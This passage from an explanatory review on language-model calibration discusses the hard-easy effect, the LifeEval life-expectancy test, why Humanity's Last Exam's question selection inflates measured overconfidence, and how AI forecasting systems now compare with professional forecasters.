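A hard test can make a model overconfident even if the material is familiar. Psychologists have long observed that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which is called the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues looked for this effect in 11 language models. Across all their tests, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They were overconfident on logic questions from a law-school entrance exam, where they averaged 58.6% accuracy, but mostly underconfident on easy science and reading questions.

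These tests differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues preregistered the study, but they describe the comparison across tests as post hoc. To vary difficulty alone, they wrote another test, LifeEval. Given a person's sex and an age the person has reached, the model guesses the age at death. It then estimates the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables provide the actual probability.

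| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The model's confidence rose by only about 0.56 points for each one-point rise in the actual probability. This produces the hard-easy effect, overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, even in a model that is calibrated on average.

The models that reason at length before answering had much less of this problem. On LifeEval, their confidence averaged 53.5% and they scored 54.2%, while the ordinary chat models' confidence averaged 66.5% and they scored 52.8%. The correlation between stated and actual probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. LifeEval may overstate how well calibrated the reasoning models are in general, because they can work out its probabilities from what they know about life expectancy,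 and few other questions allow that.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) also reports that the gap between stated confidence and accuracy was larger on hard tasks for all 12 models tested. On average, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 20 points on standard tasks and 42 points on hard ones.

This makes it hard to attribute overconfidence on a new test to distribution shift. Finlay and colleagues' model answered only about 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so much of its calibration error there may arise because the questions are hard, rather than because the subject changed from maths to general knowledge.

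Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions, has a similar problem. Its builders accepted a question with an exact answer only if several leading models got it wrong. This selection can make even a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model is 80% sure of each of 100 answers and gets 80 of them right. On a test made up of only the other 20 questions, it would be 80% confident and get every one wrong. Newer models were not used in the selection, but they may share some of the older models' errors.

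Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists accuracy and calibration error for more than 50 models. The error is similar to ECE but squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. For the 100 photographs in the first section, it would be 0.12 instead of 0.11. When the exam first came out, models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80 points. The current list is led by these three results:

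| Rank | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | 39 |
| 2 | 46.5% | 20 |
| 3 | 46.4% | 51 |

Some of this improvement required no change in how models express confidence. If a model were always 90% sure, raising its accuracy from 10% to 55% would reduce its error from 80 to 35 points. Higher accuracy alone could explain the first result in the table, where the error is consistent with an average confidence of up to about 94%, but not the second, where an error of 20 points means average confidence was at most about 67%. The second and third models have nearly the same accuracy but very different calibration errors, so difficulty alone doesn't determine how overconfident a model is.

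### Forecasts of future events

Forecasting tests confidence on events that no model can have seen in training. A scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities also penalises overconfidence directly. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected cross-entropy loss of 0.61, while a forecast of 95% has an expected loss of 0.93.

AI systems are now very good at forecasting. In September 2026, they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in October. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on another test. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records.

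*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

Badly overconfident systems would be unlikely to score this well, so poor calibration isn't inevitable on new events. But a forecasting score combines calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and none of these results includes a calibration error. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the leading systems are usually specialised products built around language models, with general-purpose models about six months behind. The questions are often of familiar kinds, even though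 the events are new. Alexander considers it an open problem how far the success extends to less traditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chances of a stock market crash.
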